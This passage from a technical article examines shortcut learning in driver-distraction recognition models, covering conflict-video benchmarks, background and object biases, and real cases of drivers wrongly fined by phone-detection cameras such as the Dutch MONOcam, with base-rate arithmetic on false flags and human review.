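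On the daytime images, DBMNet was most accurate when the front camera was held out, labelling 62.51% of images correctly. Accuracy was lower for the front-right camera, then the front-left, and lowest for the side camera, at 11.29%. The front camera sits between two of the training cameras, while the side camera's view differs most from the others. Swin, a larger transformer, reached 24.07% on the side camera.

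Across all the cross-camera and cross-dataset tests, DBMNet averaged 26.76%. The same underlying network with ordinary training averaged 21.58%, and Swin, which needs about 28 times as much computation as DBMNet, averaged 29.55%. Celona and colleagues concede that accuracy is still modest and that DBMNet often labels normal driving as a distraction.

The three older datasets they tested, State Farm, AUC and EZZ2021, all use a view much like the side camera's. After training on the other three cameras, DBMNet labelled 9.86% of State Farm images correctly, about what guessing among the ten labels would give. Duan and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on AUC, reached 60.85% on State Farm with ordinary softmax. Both tests involved new people in a new car, but only DBMNet's also involved a new viewing angle. The networks and training labels differ too, so the 51-point gap doesn't measure the effect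 of the angle alone, but it suggests that the new angle caused much of DBMNet's error.

### An unfamiliar view or a shortcut?

As in Linz, a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a network relied on a shortcut. A phone at the ear also looks different from a new angle, so a network that relied entirely on the phone could fail too. Some angles hide the evidence altogether. Wang and colleagues found that the front-left camera was good for recognising yawning, but the front-right and side cameras were poor, even for networks trained on images from those cameras.

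With the front-left camera held out, DBMNet labelled many images of other activities as "hair and makeup". Celona and colleagues rule out class imbalance, because no activity dominates the training data, and attribute the errors to poor generalisation to that view. A form of position bias may be involved: the network may have learned where hands appear in the picture during grooming, and the change of camera may have put hands from other activities in the same place. This is only a guess, and testing it would require marking the hand's real position in the cabin.

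A new vehicle is a better test of reliance on the background, provided the camera stays in the same position relative to the driver. The arm and phone should then look much the same, while the seats and windows look different. But the interior can be a shortcut only if it correlates with particular labels in the training data. In a sedan where every driver performed every activity, the dashboard is the same for phoning and drinking, so it predicts neither. A different dashboard may lower accuracy simply because the training data didn't include it, as with the trees outside the window in Linz. Researchers could test the interior's effect by cutting drivers out of the sedan images and pasting them into the van's interior. If accuracy fell as far as it does in the real van, the cause would be the interior rather than the new participants.

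The drop in score from a random split to new drivers comes closest to showing a shortcut, because the correlation between recording and label certainly exists in that case. But part of the drop occurs because people hold phones in different ways, which makes new drivers harder to classify. 100-Driver could help separate the two causes, because Wang and colleagues filmed about a quarter of the daytime drivers over several periods, with changes in clothes and light. Researchers could test a network on random frames, on familiar drivers in a new session, and on new drivers. The gap between the first two scores would come mostly from recognising recordings, and the gap between the last two from differences between people.

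Testing on held-out drivers, cameras and vehicles can expose reliance only on cues that change with them, and disentanglement and domain adaptation remove only such cues. A hand near the ear accompanies phone calls in every car and from every angle, so a network that relies on it can do well on any held-out vehicle. DBMNet's training could strengthen that reliance, since the gesture is among the features that front and side views of a call share.

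## Test videos that set background and objects against movement

Some cues accompany an action in every car, such as a hand near the ear during a phone call. To test whether a network relies on such a cue, researchers have to separate the cue from the action. In a conflict video, the cue suggests one action and the movement suggests another, and the network's label shows which had more influence.

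Researchers have developed this test mainly on general videos of human actions, such as golf, swimming and opening drawers, and all the conflict experiments described here use such videos. They show what similar kinds of network do when cues disagree, but not how often that happens in a car.

### A motionless person in every frame

A network may label any video of a golf course as a golf swing, even if the person is walking. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that recorded DAOS, point out in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* that static cues can also be in the foreground, such as a swimsuit or a guitar that nobody is playing. The magazine that may have misled I3D in Drive&Act would be a foreground cue.

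They built their conflict videos from HMDB51, a collection of short clips of 51 actions. First they cut the person out of each test clip and placed them on a picture of wavy stripes, so that the background gave no information about the action. Then they cut a person out of a single frame of another clip and pasted this motionless figure into every frame. The still figure suggests one action while the moving person performs another, and only the moving person's action counts as correct.

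The table shows the accuracy of Swin-T, a small video transformer, after three kinds of training. FAME is an older method that puts the moving parts of training clips on new backgrounds, and StillMix is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Test clips | Ordinary training | FAME | StillMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.92% | 73.79% | 74.82% |
| Striped background | 41.41% | 45.80% | 49.73% |
| Striped background and motionless person | 36.58% | 39.61% | 47.38% |

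With ordinary training, the network lost 32.5 points when the background disappeared and another 4.8 when the motionless person appeared. Shortcuts don't account for the whole drop, since a cut-out person on stripes looks strange and the pasted figure may hide part of the moving one. The first row also covers the whole test set, but only 256 of its clips had the outlines needed to cut people out.

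The network in the StillMix column labelled the same strange clips but lost only 2.4 points when the motionless person was present, compared with 4.8 for the ordinary network. About half of the ordinary network's loss therefore depended on how it was trained.

### Separate tests for background and foreground

Li and colleagues then built two larger test sets. SCUBA tests for reliance on the background. Each frame of a SCUBA clip is

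x̂_t = m_t · x_t + (1 − m_t) · b

where x_t is the original frame, b is a new background picture, and the mask m_t is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere. The new backgrounds are photographs of places, computer-generated scenes or stripes. A network that ignores backgrounds should score well.

SCUFO tests for reliance on the foreground. It repeats a single frame of a SCUBA clip, so nothing moves and the original background is gone. A network can get the label right only from the person's appearance, pose or equipment, so Li and colleagues want a low score. They also report contrasted accuracy, the share of clips that a network labels correctly when they move and incorrectly when frozen.

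These are the results on Kinetics-400, a dataset with 400 actions. TSM is a 2D convolutional network that passes some features between neighbouring frames.

| Network and training | Original | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted | Motionless person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM, ordinary | 71.13% | 37.39% | 17.22% | 22.80% | 20.15% |
| TSM, StillMix | 71.28% | 40.48% | 5.23% | 36.07% | 25.73% |
| Swin-T, ordinary | 73.95% | 41.74% | 18.17% | 25.93% | 25.25% |
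| Swin-T, FAME | 73.81% | 48.79% | 21.27% | 30.03% | 29.50% |
| Swin-T, StillMix | 73.86% | 44.10% | 5.51% | 39.41% | 30.77% |

The ordinary Swin-T labelled 41.74% of the moving clips correctly. For 15.81% of all clips (41.74 − 25.93), it also labelled the frozen version correctly, so 38% of its correct answers didn't require movement. With StillMix, that share falls to 11%.

The three versions of Swin-T score within 0.14 points of each other on the original clips, so an ordinary test would make them look equally good. FAME gives the best SCUBA score but worsens the SCUFO score, probably because a network that can no longer use the background relies more on clothing and equipment. Pasting drivers into new car interiors during training might have the same side effect.

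People could still recognise the actions in SCUBA clips. Paid online workers confirmed the labelled action in 85% to 96% of them, depending on the source dataset. Their task was easier than the network's, though, because they only had to say whether the moving parts showed a named action, while the network had to choose from up to 400 actions.

### Mixing still frames into training

StillMix first trains a separate image network to predict the action from single frames. Frames that this network labels with high confidence contain strong static cues, and they go into a bank. During the main training, StillMix blends a frame z from the bank into every frame of some of the clips:

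x̃_t = λ · x_t + (1 − λ) · z

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the clip keeps its original label. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the clip and 50 in the still frame, a λ of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140.

In driver video, the bank might contain a frame with an open magazine that the image network confidently labels "reading magazine". StillMix would blend this frame into clips of drinking, phoning and putting on a seat belt, and each clip would keep its own label. A faint magazine would then appear with many actions, so it would be less useful for predicting which one is happening.

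StillMix's gains are smaller on real footage. On ARAS, a set of real videos with unusual settings, it raised Swin-T's accuracy from 60.17% to 62.49%, compared with a gain of 5.5 points on the clips with a motionless person. Choosing frames with the image network instead of at random raised TSM's contrasted accuracy only from 24.49% to 24.60% on one dataset and by about two points on another.

A phone at the ear is a static cue, but it is also the right cue for detecting a call. A good driver model should recognise a call from a frozen frame, and SCUFO would count that against it. Training that weakens reliance on every static cue could make the model rely less on the phone as well as the magazine, and more on the movement of the arm.

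### Counting the labels that come from the background

A low score on altered clips doesn't show what misled a model, so Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, also counted how often the wrong label matched the background. They used an existing test set, HAT Action Swap, which places a person performing one action on the background of another action, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Swap human accuracy is the share of videos that a model labels with the person's action, and swap background error is the share it labels with the action associated with the background.

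Slow-Only, which Dontoh and colleagues also trained on driver video, predicted the person's action in 11.71% of the videos and the background's in 26.24%. If the pasted people had merely disrupted its predictions, its errors should have been scattered over the other 399 of its 400 labels, and few would have matched the background. The frequent matches with the background are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a fall in accuracy.

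The researchers compared this network with video-language models, which answer questions about a video in words, by giving every model five options: the person's action, the action associated with the background and three random actions.

| Model | Person's action | Background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.81% | 55.41% |
| CLIP | 29.25% | 53.66% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.46% | 58.91% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.29% | 48.84% |
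| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.73% | 48.39% |

CLIP and SigLIP2, which match images with text, received only the middle frame of each video. InternVL3, a video-language model, did best, but even its larger version chose the background's action slightly more often than the person's. Making the model nearly ten times larger improved its accuracy on the person's action but hardly changed the background error. Giving it more frames raised that accuracy and reduced the background error.

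The bias also varied widely with the background. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" for 89.09% of the videos. When it came from a clip of someone playing the clarinet, CLIP never predicted the background's label, presumably because people play the clarinet in many places. A car interior that is the same for every activity should also cause little bias, so objects and gestures are more likely shortcuts than the background in driver video.

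### What 3.78% and 9.85% measure

Zhou and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy and report the main result for each as a percentage-point reduction in swap background error.

The researchers trained versions of Slow-Only on 50 actions. In one version, they gave the network a second copy of each video that showed only the person, and let it learn how much weight to give each copy. This lowered the background error, the share of test videos labelled with the background's action, by 3.78 percentage points, from 23.42% to 19.64%. Accuracy on ordinary videos rose from 49.93% to 52.03%. The network still chose the background's action more often than the person's, which it chose in 12.80% of the test videos. Removing the whole background cut the background error to 2.09%, but accuracy on ordinary videos fell to 23.46%.

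Adding training clips of people pasted onto random backgrounds was simpler and reduced the error more. The background error of the unmodified Slow-Only fell by nine points, to 14.41%, but the model did 3.4 points worse on ordinary videos. Some of the improvement may come from training on pasted people, since the test videos also contain them.

The 9.85-point reduction came from changing the prompt for GPT-4o mini, without retraining. A hand-written instruction to consider only the person lowered the background error by 4.75 points compared with a neutral question. A second model, GPT-4.1, then wrote 20 prompts in succession and was given the scores after each one. The best of these prompts lowered the error by 9.85 points.

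The second figure does not show that prompting is the better remedy, because it comes from a different model, tested with five options per video, where background errors are more common to begin with. Telling a model to ignore the background would also do little if the model mistakes an empty hand for a phone call, since the hand is not part of the background.

### Familiar pairs of object and action

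In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) suspect that networks rely on the object as a cue to the action. They treat each action as a verb paired with an object, such as "opening" and "drawer". A network trains on some pairs and must then recognise new combinations of the same verbs and objects. If its training videos often show drawers closing but never opening, it may recognise the drawer in a video of one opening and label the action "closing".

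In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on data in which each verb was tied to a particular object, then tested it on other combinations. It still recognised the objects well but did worse than random guessing on the verbs, so the objects must have led it to the wrong verbs. In another experiment, the data included every combination of ten verbs and ten objects, and a network learned the objects much faster than the verbs. This fits the earlier finding that networks tend to rely on the cue that is easier to learn.

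Two measures show how far this happens in ordinary training. Both look only at the network's wrong answers on new pairs:

FSP = wrong answers that name a pair from training / all wrong answers

FCP = wrong answers that name a frequent training pair / all wrong answers

FSP stands for False Seen Prediction and FCP for False Co-occurrence Prediction. A pair is frequent if its training clip count is more than one standard deviation above the average.

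Suppose a driver model has trained on many clips of reading a magazine and none of putting one down. It misclassifies 60 of 100 test clips showing action-object pairs that were not in its training data. In 38 of those 60 errors it predicts a pair from training, and in 17 of the 38 that pair is a frequent one, such as "reading magazine". FSP is then 38/60 = 63% and FCP is 17/60 = 28%.

Those values are close to what Ahn and colleagues measured for C2C, an existing method, on 79,000 clips of people handling everyday objects. During training, its FSP rose from 53% to 63% and its FCP from 26% to 29%. The dataset contains only 12.8% of all possible pairs, so random errors would rarely name a training pair. However, many possible pairs make no sense, and even a network that didn't rely on the shortcut would seldom predict them. The breakdown of the errors is therefore more informative. In the CLIP-based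 version of C2C, most wrong answers that named a training pair had the right object and the wrong verb.

The researchers' method, RCORE, changes training in two ways. First, it pastes an object from one clip into the moving part of another to create verb-object pairs that the training set lacks, and penalises the network for scoring frequent pairs above the new one. Second, it trains the network to give different features to a clip and its reversal, and to predict the verb with low confidence when the frames are shuffled. C2C gave forward and reversed clips nearly the same features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

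With RCORE, FSP fell to 44%. Accuracy on new pairs in the test set rose from 30.08% to 33.90%, while accuracy on familiar pairs fell from 46.31% to 44.99%. So the measured bias shrank more than the number of errors did.

Reversing videos should help with pairs of actions such as opening and closing a bottle, which I3D often confused on Drive&Act. It would help little with phone calls, because a driver holding a phone for three seconds looks much the same in reverse. Pasting other objects into the driver's hand seems more promising for these. FSP and FCP would also be easy to compute for drivers, because the finest labels in Drive&Act already name an action, an object and a place. *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* counts 372 such combinations.

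### Video-language models in the cabin

Researchers usually test general video-language models zero-shot, meaning without training examples from the task. A model not trained on driver recordings cannot have learned the coincidences in them, such as that a magazine in view is nearly always being read. It may have learned similar ones elsewhere, as InternVL3's background errors suggest.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InCarEmo*, did this with 270 clips of trained participants in parked cars acting out distracted behaviour, such as drinking, smoking and using a phone. The 7-billion-parameter version of the video-language model Qwen2.5-VL labelled 61.17% correctly, the 3-billion version 37.00%, and GPT-4o 49.45%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on their own clips reached 81.06%.

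The models may have scored low zero-shot because they relied on a shortcut, missed a small object, or applied a label differently from the annotators. A model could also score high by using a shortcut, and the model trained on the acted clips had more opportunity to learn one, since actors may all raise a phone in the same way. Yang and colleagues did not test videos in which the cues conflict, so their scores can't distinguish these explanations. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

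The evidence for still images is more direct. *Zero-Shot Distracted Driver Detection via Vision Language Models with Double Decoupling* (Miyata, Miyata and Morris, 2026) found that CLIP tends to group images by who the driver is rather than what the driver is doing. For one driver, CLIP labelled 93.3% of the images of right-hand texting, touching hair and reaching behind as safe driving.

CLIP turns each image and each activity description into a list of numbers. To remove the driver's appearance, the researchers averaged the lists for all images of a driver and subtracted that average from each one. They also reworded the descriptions and moved their lists further apart. Accuracy over ten activities rose from 66.5% to 75.9%. For the driver with the 93.3% error, the new method's accuracy on the same three activities was 94.4%.

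Subtracting the average without the other two changes lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 52.5%, so the earlier result does not prove that appearance caused the errors. The average also contains the seat, the lighting and the camera angle, and Miyata and colleagues attribute the errors to imaging conditions as well as appearance. In use, the system would need varied images of each new driver before it could compute the average.

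Further training on driver data can reintroduce shortcut learning. In early experiments for *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems*, a model could not distinguish reading a newspaper from reading a magazine. The researchers rewrote the training descriptions to emphasise contextual cues that separate the two. If any of those cues only happened to appear with the magazine in these recordings, the new descriptions could teach the model a shortcut.

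### A phone in a holder and an empty hand

A cabin version of the conflict test would be easier to make than the general ones, because a driver can perform the conflict in front of the camera and nobody has to cut out figures. Testing for a shortcut in phone detection takes five kinds of clip:

| Driver's hand | Phone | Handheld call? | What a "talking on phone" label would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
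| At the ear | In that hand | Yes | Correct answer |
| At the ear, empty | Out of view | No | Reliance on the gesture |
| On the wheel | In a holder | No | Reliance on the object |
| At the ear, empty | In a holder | No | Use of both cues without checking that the hand holds the phone |
| On the wheel | Out of view | No | Some other cause |

The fourth kind of test is easy to overlook. It is needed because a network that requires both a visible phone and a raised hand would pass the second and third tests, yet raise a false alarm when a driver with a phone on the dashboard leans on an elbow.

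The same driver should record all five clips in the same car and light, so that the clips differ in nothing else. The empty hand should sometimes stay as still as a hand holding a phone, because a model could otherwise use the scratching movement to tell the two apart. The driver should keep quiet while the phone is in the holder, or the clip may show a hands-free call.

Researchers could instead edit existing recordings. The DAOS dataset of Li and colleagues marks where objects are in the picture, which would help researchers find the phone in a clip of a call and erase it. However, a box around a phone also contains fingers, and erasing leaves traces that could affect the model's label. Making the same edit elsewhere in the picture would show how much the traces alone affect the label.

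No driver study appears to have built the full set, although several contain parts of it. Ahsani and Khalaj include a hand on the hair among their activities, and Miyata and colleagues' images include drivers touching their hair or glasses. Both studies give the gesture its own label, so a correct answer does not show what a model without that label would do. In Sabry and colleagues' recordings, I3D misclassified a bottle as a phone when a driver held it in a caller's position. This comes close to a conflict between object and movement, but nobody planned it as a test or filmed matching clips with an empty hand.

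*Preventing Handheld Phone Distraction for Drivers by Sensing the Gripping Hand* (2021) tested the contrast between a held phone and one in a holder more systematically, though without a camera. It compared four handheld situations with seven hands-free ones, using the phone's microphones to detect whether a hand was gripping it. With fourteen users, the system detected handheld use 99.8% of the time on average. It measures the contact between hand and phone directly, whereas a video model has to infer it from the picture.

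## Gestures taken for phone calls on the road

Drivers on public roads sometimes recreate a conflict clip by accident when they raise a hand to the head in front of a camera used to detect phone use. Two kinds of camera system have reportedly classified such gestures as phone use. Roadside cameras photograph passing cars, and software analyses the still images. Cameras inside delivery vans film the driver continuously, which is closer to the setup of the video models in the experiments. For most of these incidents, the only public evidence is the driver's account and at most one or two photographs.

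### An empty hand on the A2

In early November 2023, Tim Hanssen, a Dutch IT specialist, received a fine of €380, plus €9 in administrative costs, for holding a mobile device while driving on the A2 motorway near Weert. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 860* collects ten reports of the case, several of which spell his name Hansen or Hansenn. Hanssen's own blog post dates the alleged offence to mid-October, while the broadcaster RTL dates it to late October.

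Hanssen did not remember using his phone that day, so he looked up the photo, which shows his hand against the side of his head. On closer inspection the hand is empty, according to an Oddity Central report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The fine and the position of the hand are well documented. Hanssen says he was scratching his head, which a still photo cannot confirm because it does not show movement. He appealed, a process that could take up to 26 weeks. Neither Oddity Central nor The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* (2024) reports the outcome or quotes a reply from the police.

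The camera system was MONOcam, which the Dutch police designed themselves. The Algorithm Register, where Dutch public bodies explain the algorithms they use, describes how MONOcam works. A video camera sends images to a laptop, where the software finds each number plate and then the matching windscreen. It then searches the driver's side of the windscreen for hands, mobile devices and phone holders. If it finds a device that is in a hand and not in a holder, it saves the photos as a possible offence.

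MONOcam is therefore closer to the older two-stage pipeline than to an end-to-end video model. A pipeline can still contain a shortcut, because each detector is a network trained on labelled pictures. A phone detector might report a phone partly because a hand is near an ear.

Hanssen, who works on image-analysis algorithms, suspects that this happened because the training set contained few or no photos of an empty hand at the ear. He recommends adding some.

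The Jerusalem Post also describes an experiment by Hanssen in which an AI system correctly labelled a pen when he held it, but labelled it a toothbrush when it was close to a mouth. That looks like position bias, since only the pen's position changed. However, Hanssen could not test MONOcam, and his experiment apparently used other software. The result makes his explanation plausible but does not show that the police system had the same fault.

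### An ice pack and a phone in its mount

On 2 July 2025, a woman identified in reports only as Floortje drove along the A2 near Boxtel holding an ice pack to her cheek, having just had her wisdom teeth out. Marconi's *Dutch driver fined €439 for being on the phone* reports that she was later surprised by a €439 fine for holding an "electronic mobile device". The fine went to her boyfriend, who owned the car.

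After requesting the photo, she pointed out that the ice pack is much bigger than a phone and that her own phone is visible in its holder. PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* repeats her account and reports that she planned to contest the fine. Neither article gives an outcome or an official reply.

Hanssen's explanation fits this case less well because the driver was holding an ice pack. The software may have relied on the position of her hand, or it may have misclassified the ice pack as a phone because of its appearance. It may also have detected her raised hand and the phone in the holder separately, and flagged the photo because both were present.

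MONOcam is supposed to ignore phones in holders, but the reports do not identify the camera system, and the Netherlands had two by then. The Government of the Netherlands' *Sharp decrease in number of entry ban violations* (2025) said in June 2025 that a new kind of smart camera had "very recently" come into use. These cameras belong to the Public Prosecution Service, which bought 50 of them, according to DutchNews' *Smart camera can tell you're using your phone while driving* (2025).

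Mulach's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?* describes a fine in Queensland, Australia, that involved a phone but no gesture. A driver named Anthony received a penalty of A$1,161 and four demerit points for allegedly having a phone on his lap in Brisbane on 1 March 2024. The two photos on the notice show the phone on a windscreen mount, which is legal. After CarExpert, Mulach's publication, investigated the case, the Queensland Revenue Office told Anthony that it had withdrawn the fine.

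This is the only one of the fines that officials are known to have corrected, and the evidence of the error doesn't depend on the driver's word, because the photos contradict the notice. The software may have shown object bias by responding to a visible phone regardless of where it was. But in Queensland the software only selects images for an official to assess, and the article does not state whether the software or the official judged the phone to be on the driver's lap.

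### A beard in a delivery van

Amazon began installing Netradyne cameras in its delivery vans in 2021. Each has four lenses, which cover the road, the driver and the sides of the van. *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023) reports a claim by Amber Girts, a driver who described the system on TikTok, that the camera recorded a colleague as being on the phone when he was scratching his beard. He received a "driver distracted" violation, which "they disputed".

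The evidence here is weaker than for the fines. Girts was describing somebody else's experience, and the article gives no name, date or footage, nor the result of the dispute. A van camera films continuously, so unlike a photo, its recording can show a hand moving back and forth through a beard. If the account is accurate, the software missed or did not use evidence in the recording that the driver was not on the phone. The article does not explain whether the software analyses clips or single frames.

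Girts also complained that drinking coffee counts as distraction. If the driver really was drinking, the complaint would be about the rule rather than a recognition error, and more training data would not change the rule.

Amazon told Royle that the cameras help keep drivers and communities safe, and that claims of any other purpose are incorrect. It reported that the collision rate had fallen 35% since the cameras were introduced, and that distracted driving had also fallen. These programme-wide figures do not resolve the beard incident, because a fleet can have fewer collisions while its cameras still mistake scratching for phoning.

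*Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (Vice, 2021) had earlier reported larger figures from Amazon, including a 75% fall in distracted driving. If that figure came from the cameras, drivers could have caused part of the fall by avoiding gestures that trigger alerts or by covering the lens. One driver in Kentucky told Vice that most drivers at his company put stickers over the cameras.

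### What the photos cannot establish

Earlier experiments make a gesture shortcut plausible in these cases. A closed-set classifier has to give an unlisted gesture one of its known labels, and I3D appeared to recognise some phone calls from the driver's wrist. But a single wrong result could have several causes, and outsiders cannot rerun the software on altered images to test them.

MONOcam also produces false positives unrelated to gestures. For *Values? Camera? Action!* (2024), a researcher spent more than 120 hours observing Dutch traffic police using the system. In the rain, the software sometimes identified windscreen wipers as phones. Low light made the photos grainy, and coatings on some windscreens partly hid the driver behind coloured glare. A detector that makes the wiper error may be responding to a dark, narrow shape, and a finger or a shadow beside the head could produce the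 same error.

News reports are also a biased sample, because they leave out drivers who scratch an ear and are not fined. Nobody outside the police can therefore tell what share of such gestures lead to a flag.

It would help to know how many training images showed an empty hand at the ear and how many showed a phone there. The developers told the researcher that they had collected images in varied weather and had tested the models on people wearing face masks when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The study does not mention empty hands near the ear. According to the Algorithm Register, the police delete the video recordings used in development afterwards, so an outsider may not be able to check later.

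The other is the software's scores on images of empty hands. Suppose the police photographed 1,000 volunteers twice in the same cars and light, once with an empty hand at the ear and once with both hands on the wheel. If the software flagged 200 of the raised-hand images and one of the others, the raised hand would be causing most of the false flags. If people could easily see that those 200 hands were empty, the training count would help to show whether the network had learned the error from its data.

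Photos from ordinary roadside checks cannot replace such volunteers, because MONOcam deletes the photos it does not flag. This protects the privacy of innocent drivers but also removes the comparison group.

### Why one flag in three could be wrong

Even a system with a low error rate can produce many false flags when few drivers are phoning. Suppose one million drivers pass a camera and 1% of them are holding a phone. The software flags 90% of those drivers and 0.5% of the others.

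Of 1,000,000 drivers, 10,000 have a phone, and the software flags 9,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 4,950 of the other 990,000, or one in 200. Even with that low error rate, about 35% of all flags (4,950 / 13,950) would be wrong.

In general, the share of flags that are wrong is

W = (1 − q)f / (qd + (1 − q)f)

where q is the share of drivers holding a phone, d is the share of those drivers whom the software flags, and f is the share of other drivers whom it flags. The result depends strongly on q, as the table shows for the same software on three different roads.

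| Drivers holding a phone | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 4,750 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 35.5% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 4,995 | 84.7% |

These rates are invented, but they show why a test set that is half phone calls is a poor guide to how often flags are wrong on the road. If the same software were tested on equal numbers of phone users and other drivers, only 0.6% of its flags would be wrong.

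Here, q is the share of drivers holding a phone at the moment they pass the camera. DutchNews cites an estimate by Dutch prosecutors that three quarters of drivers use a handheld phone at some point, but that figure is not q, because it would include a driver who sends one message a week.

A shortcut can make f vary with circumstances. If the software mainly flags drivers with a hand near the head, its false flags will mostly fall on people who rest an elbow on the window or have a toothache. The average could remain at 0.5% while those drivers' risk of a false flag is many times higher.

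### Human review

A photo flagged by MONOcam leads to a fine only if two police officers approve it. The officer beside the road judges each photo first, and a colleague then checks the ones that officer approved. The police call this the four-eyes principle.

In the example above, suppose a reviewer rejects 95% of the false flags and approves all the correct ones. About 248 of the 9,248 fines would then be wrong, or 2.7%. If a second reviewer independently rejected 95% of those, about 12 wrong fines would remain, or 0.1%.

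The second calculation assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. But they look at the same photo, and a closed hand that looks like a phone to one officer may well look like one to the other. In the worst case, the second officer approves everything the first approved, and 248 wrong fines remain. Reviewers can also make the same mistake as the software if they rely on the same gesture.

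In a review observed for *Values? Camera? Action!*, one photo showed a hand but hardly any phone. An experienced officer considered it a hit because of the driver's posture and gaze direction. A newer colleague was unsure, so the experienced officer gave way, saying "When in doubt, throw it out", and they deleted the photo.

Nearly every officer in the study used some version of that phrase, so review probably removes many false flags. But some applied it very strictly, while others approved photos in which the "phone" could just as well have been a pen. The manual gives criteria, such as how many sections of the fingers should be visible. However, only one officer per team had formal training, and the others learned from that colleague. After the study, the police reminded key users of the criteria and the four-eyes principle, and considered more training.

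People also make this mistake without software. DutchNews' *Driver fined for poking in his ear* (2009) reports that police fined a man from Amstelveen €150 for using a phone when, by his account, he was clearing water from his ear after a shower. He offered to show the officers his call log, but they told him to take it to court. A reviewer who associates that gesture with phoning is less likely to catch a detector's errors if the detector has learned the same association.

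This may explain Hanssen's case. Oddity Central reports that a person confirmed his fine after looking at the photo, although his hand appears empty on closer inspection. The reviewer may have judged by the posture or looked too briefly, but no published source establishes which. In the ice pack case, the articles do not mention whether anyone checked the photo before the fine was sent.

In Queensland, an authorised official is supposed to assess every image that the software selects. The phone was plainly on its mount, so a hidden hand or an ambiguous gesture cannot explain the mistake. The official may have trusted the software's selection too much or made a clerical error, but the article gives no explanation from the revenue office. In September 2023, the Queensland government admitted that a human input error in this system had wrongly given almost 2,000 drivers double demerit points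 and led to 626 mistaken licence suspensions. Those drivers had committed offences, so the error did not come from the images.

In 2021, Amazon described a different arrangement to Vice, in which employees manually review events that someone appeals. A false event therefore enters the driver's record unless someone disputes it. Four drivers and the owner of a delivery company told Vice that appeals were usually impossible, although Amazon had an online portal for submitting them. The owner added that there were too many events to review and that Amazon rarely overturned one.

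To earn the top rating, which the bonus depended on, a delivery company had to register fewer than five distraction events per 100 routes. Talking on the phone counted as a distraction event, so one gesture mistaken for a phone call would use up a quarter of the four events allowed.

Appeals depend on drivers being able to see the evidence. Hanssen and Floortje could both obtain their photos. Dutch drivers have had online access to MONOcam photos since March 2023. Before then, some officers emailed the photo to a police station where the driver could view it, while others told drivers to lodge a formal objection. A former Amazon driver in Texas told Vice that his company had asked Amazon for the images of his recorded events and received no answer.

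### How many fines, and how many mistakes

The number of Dutch phone fines rose 50%, from 165,408 in 2024 to 248,020 in 2025, according to *Overtredingen 2025* (2026), an annual summary by CJIB, the agency that collects the fines. These totals include fines given to cyclists.

The Public Prosecution Service's smart cameras record a growing share of these offences. In 2025 they recorded over 73,000, or about 29%, according to Security Management's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025*. In the first four months of 2026, when forty of the cameras were in use, they recorded 79,014 out of 134,752, or 59%, according to Security Management's *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag*.

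These totals don't show how many fines were wrong. If one in every 1,000 of the smart-camera fines was a mistake, 79 people would have been wrongly fined in those four months, or 790 if the rate was one in 100. A handful of newspaper stories could result from either rate.

Counting successful appeals would give only a minimum for the number of wrongful fines. Some drivers pay because they cannot remember what they were doing that day, and others pay to avoid the trouble of appealing. The fine had reached €440 by May 2026, according to NL Times' *Dutch traffic fines among Europe's highest* (2026), which gives drivers a reason to object. But an officer in the MONOcam study said that an objection can take up to a year and that people who neglect to pay in the meantime can end up in serious debt. Independent reviewers could produce a better estimate by checking a random sample of photos that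 led to fines, including uncontested fines.

### Mirror checks and the view of the road

Amazon's drivers also complained about alerts for looking in a mirror. A former driver in Alabama told Vice that the camera recorded a distraction when he turned to check a mirror before changing lanes. The software may have detected the head movement correctly but wrongly treated it as distraction. A camera that films only the driver cannot record the lane change that explains the movement.

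Dontoh and colleagues argue for adding a view of the road partly because models without one may classify mirror checks, or glances at pedestrians and hazards, as distraction. Their December 2025 experiment tests this idea only indirectly, because none of its six categories is a mirror check. Adjusting a mirror counts as grooming, and "head turned" means turning away from the road in a way that suggests a loss of awareness.

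However, the annotators watched both views when they labelled the clips, so that they could tell a purposeful glance from a distraction. If they labelled purposeful glances as normal driving, two clips with the same head movement could have different labels, and only the road view would distinguish them. The road view should then have helped noticeably with "head turned".

Adding the road view improved SlowOnly's results on that category only modestly, a gain Dontoh and colleagues call marginal. All three networks had difficulty classifying "head turned" with either input, and often confused it with grooming or using the radio. Footage of the road cannot resolve these confusions, which depend on what the driver's hands and eyes are doing. The researchers recommend modelling gaze explicitly and processing the two views separately before combining them.

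The experiment has no separate result for mirror checks, so it does not establish whether road context can be used to distinguish a safe check from a distraction. To test this, researchers would need clips of drivers checking a mirror before a lane change and clips of drivers glancing in the same direction, for equally long, at something irrelevant. They could then compare false alarms with and without the road view.

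The road view could also introduce a shortcut. Drivers often turn their heads at junctions for good reason, so a network might learn to treat every head turn at a junction as safe, including a look at a phone on the passenger seat. The road view would also do little to help in Hanssen's case, because the motorway ahead looks the same whether the driver is phoning or scratching his head.

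## What official tests check, and a test that would expose a shortcut

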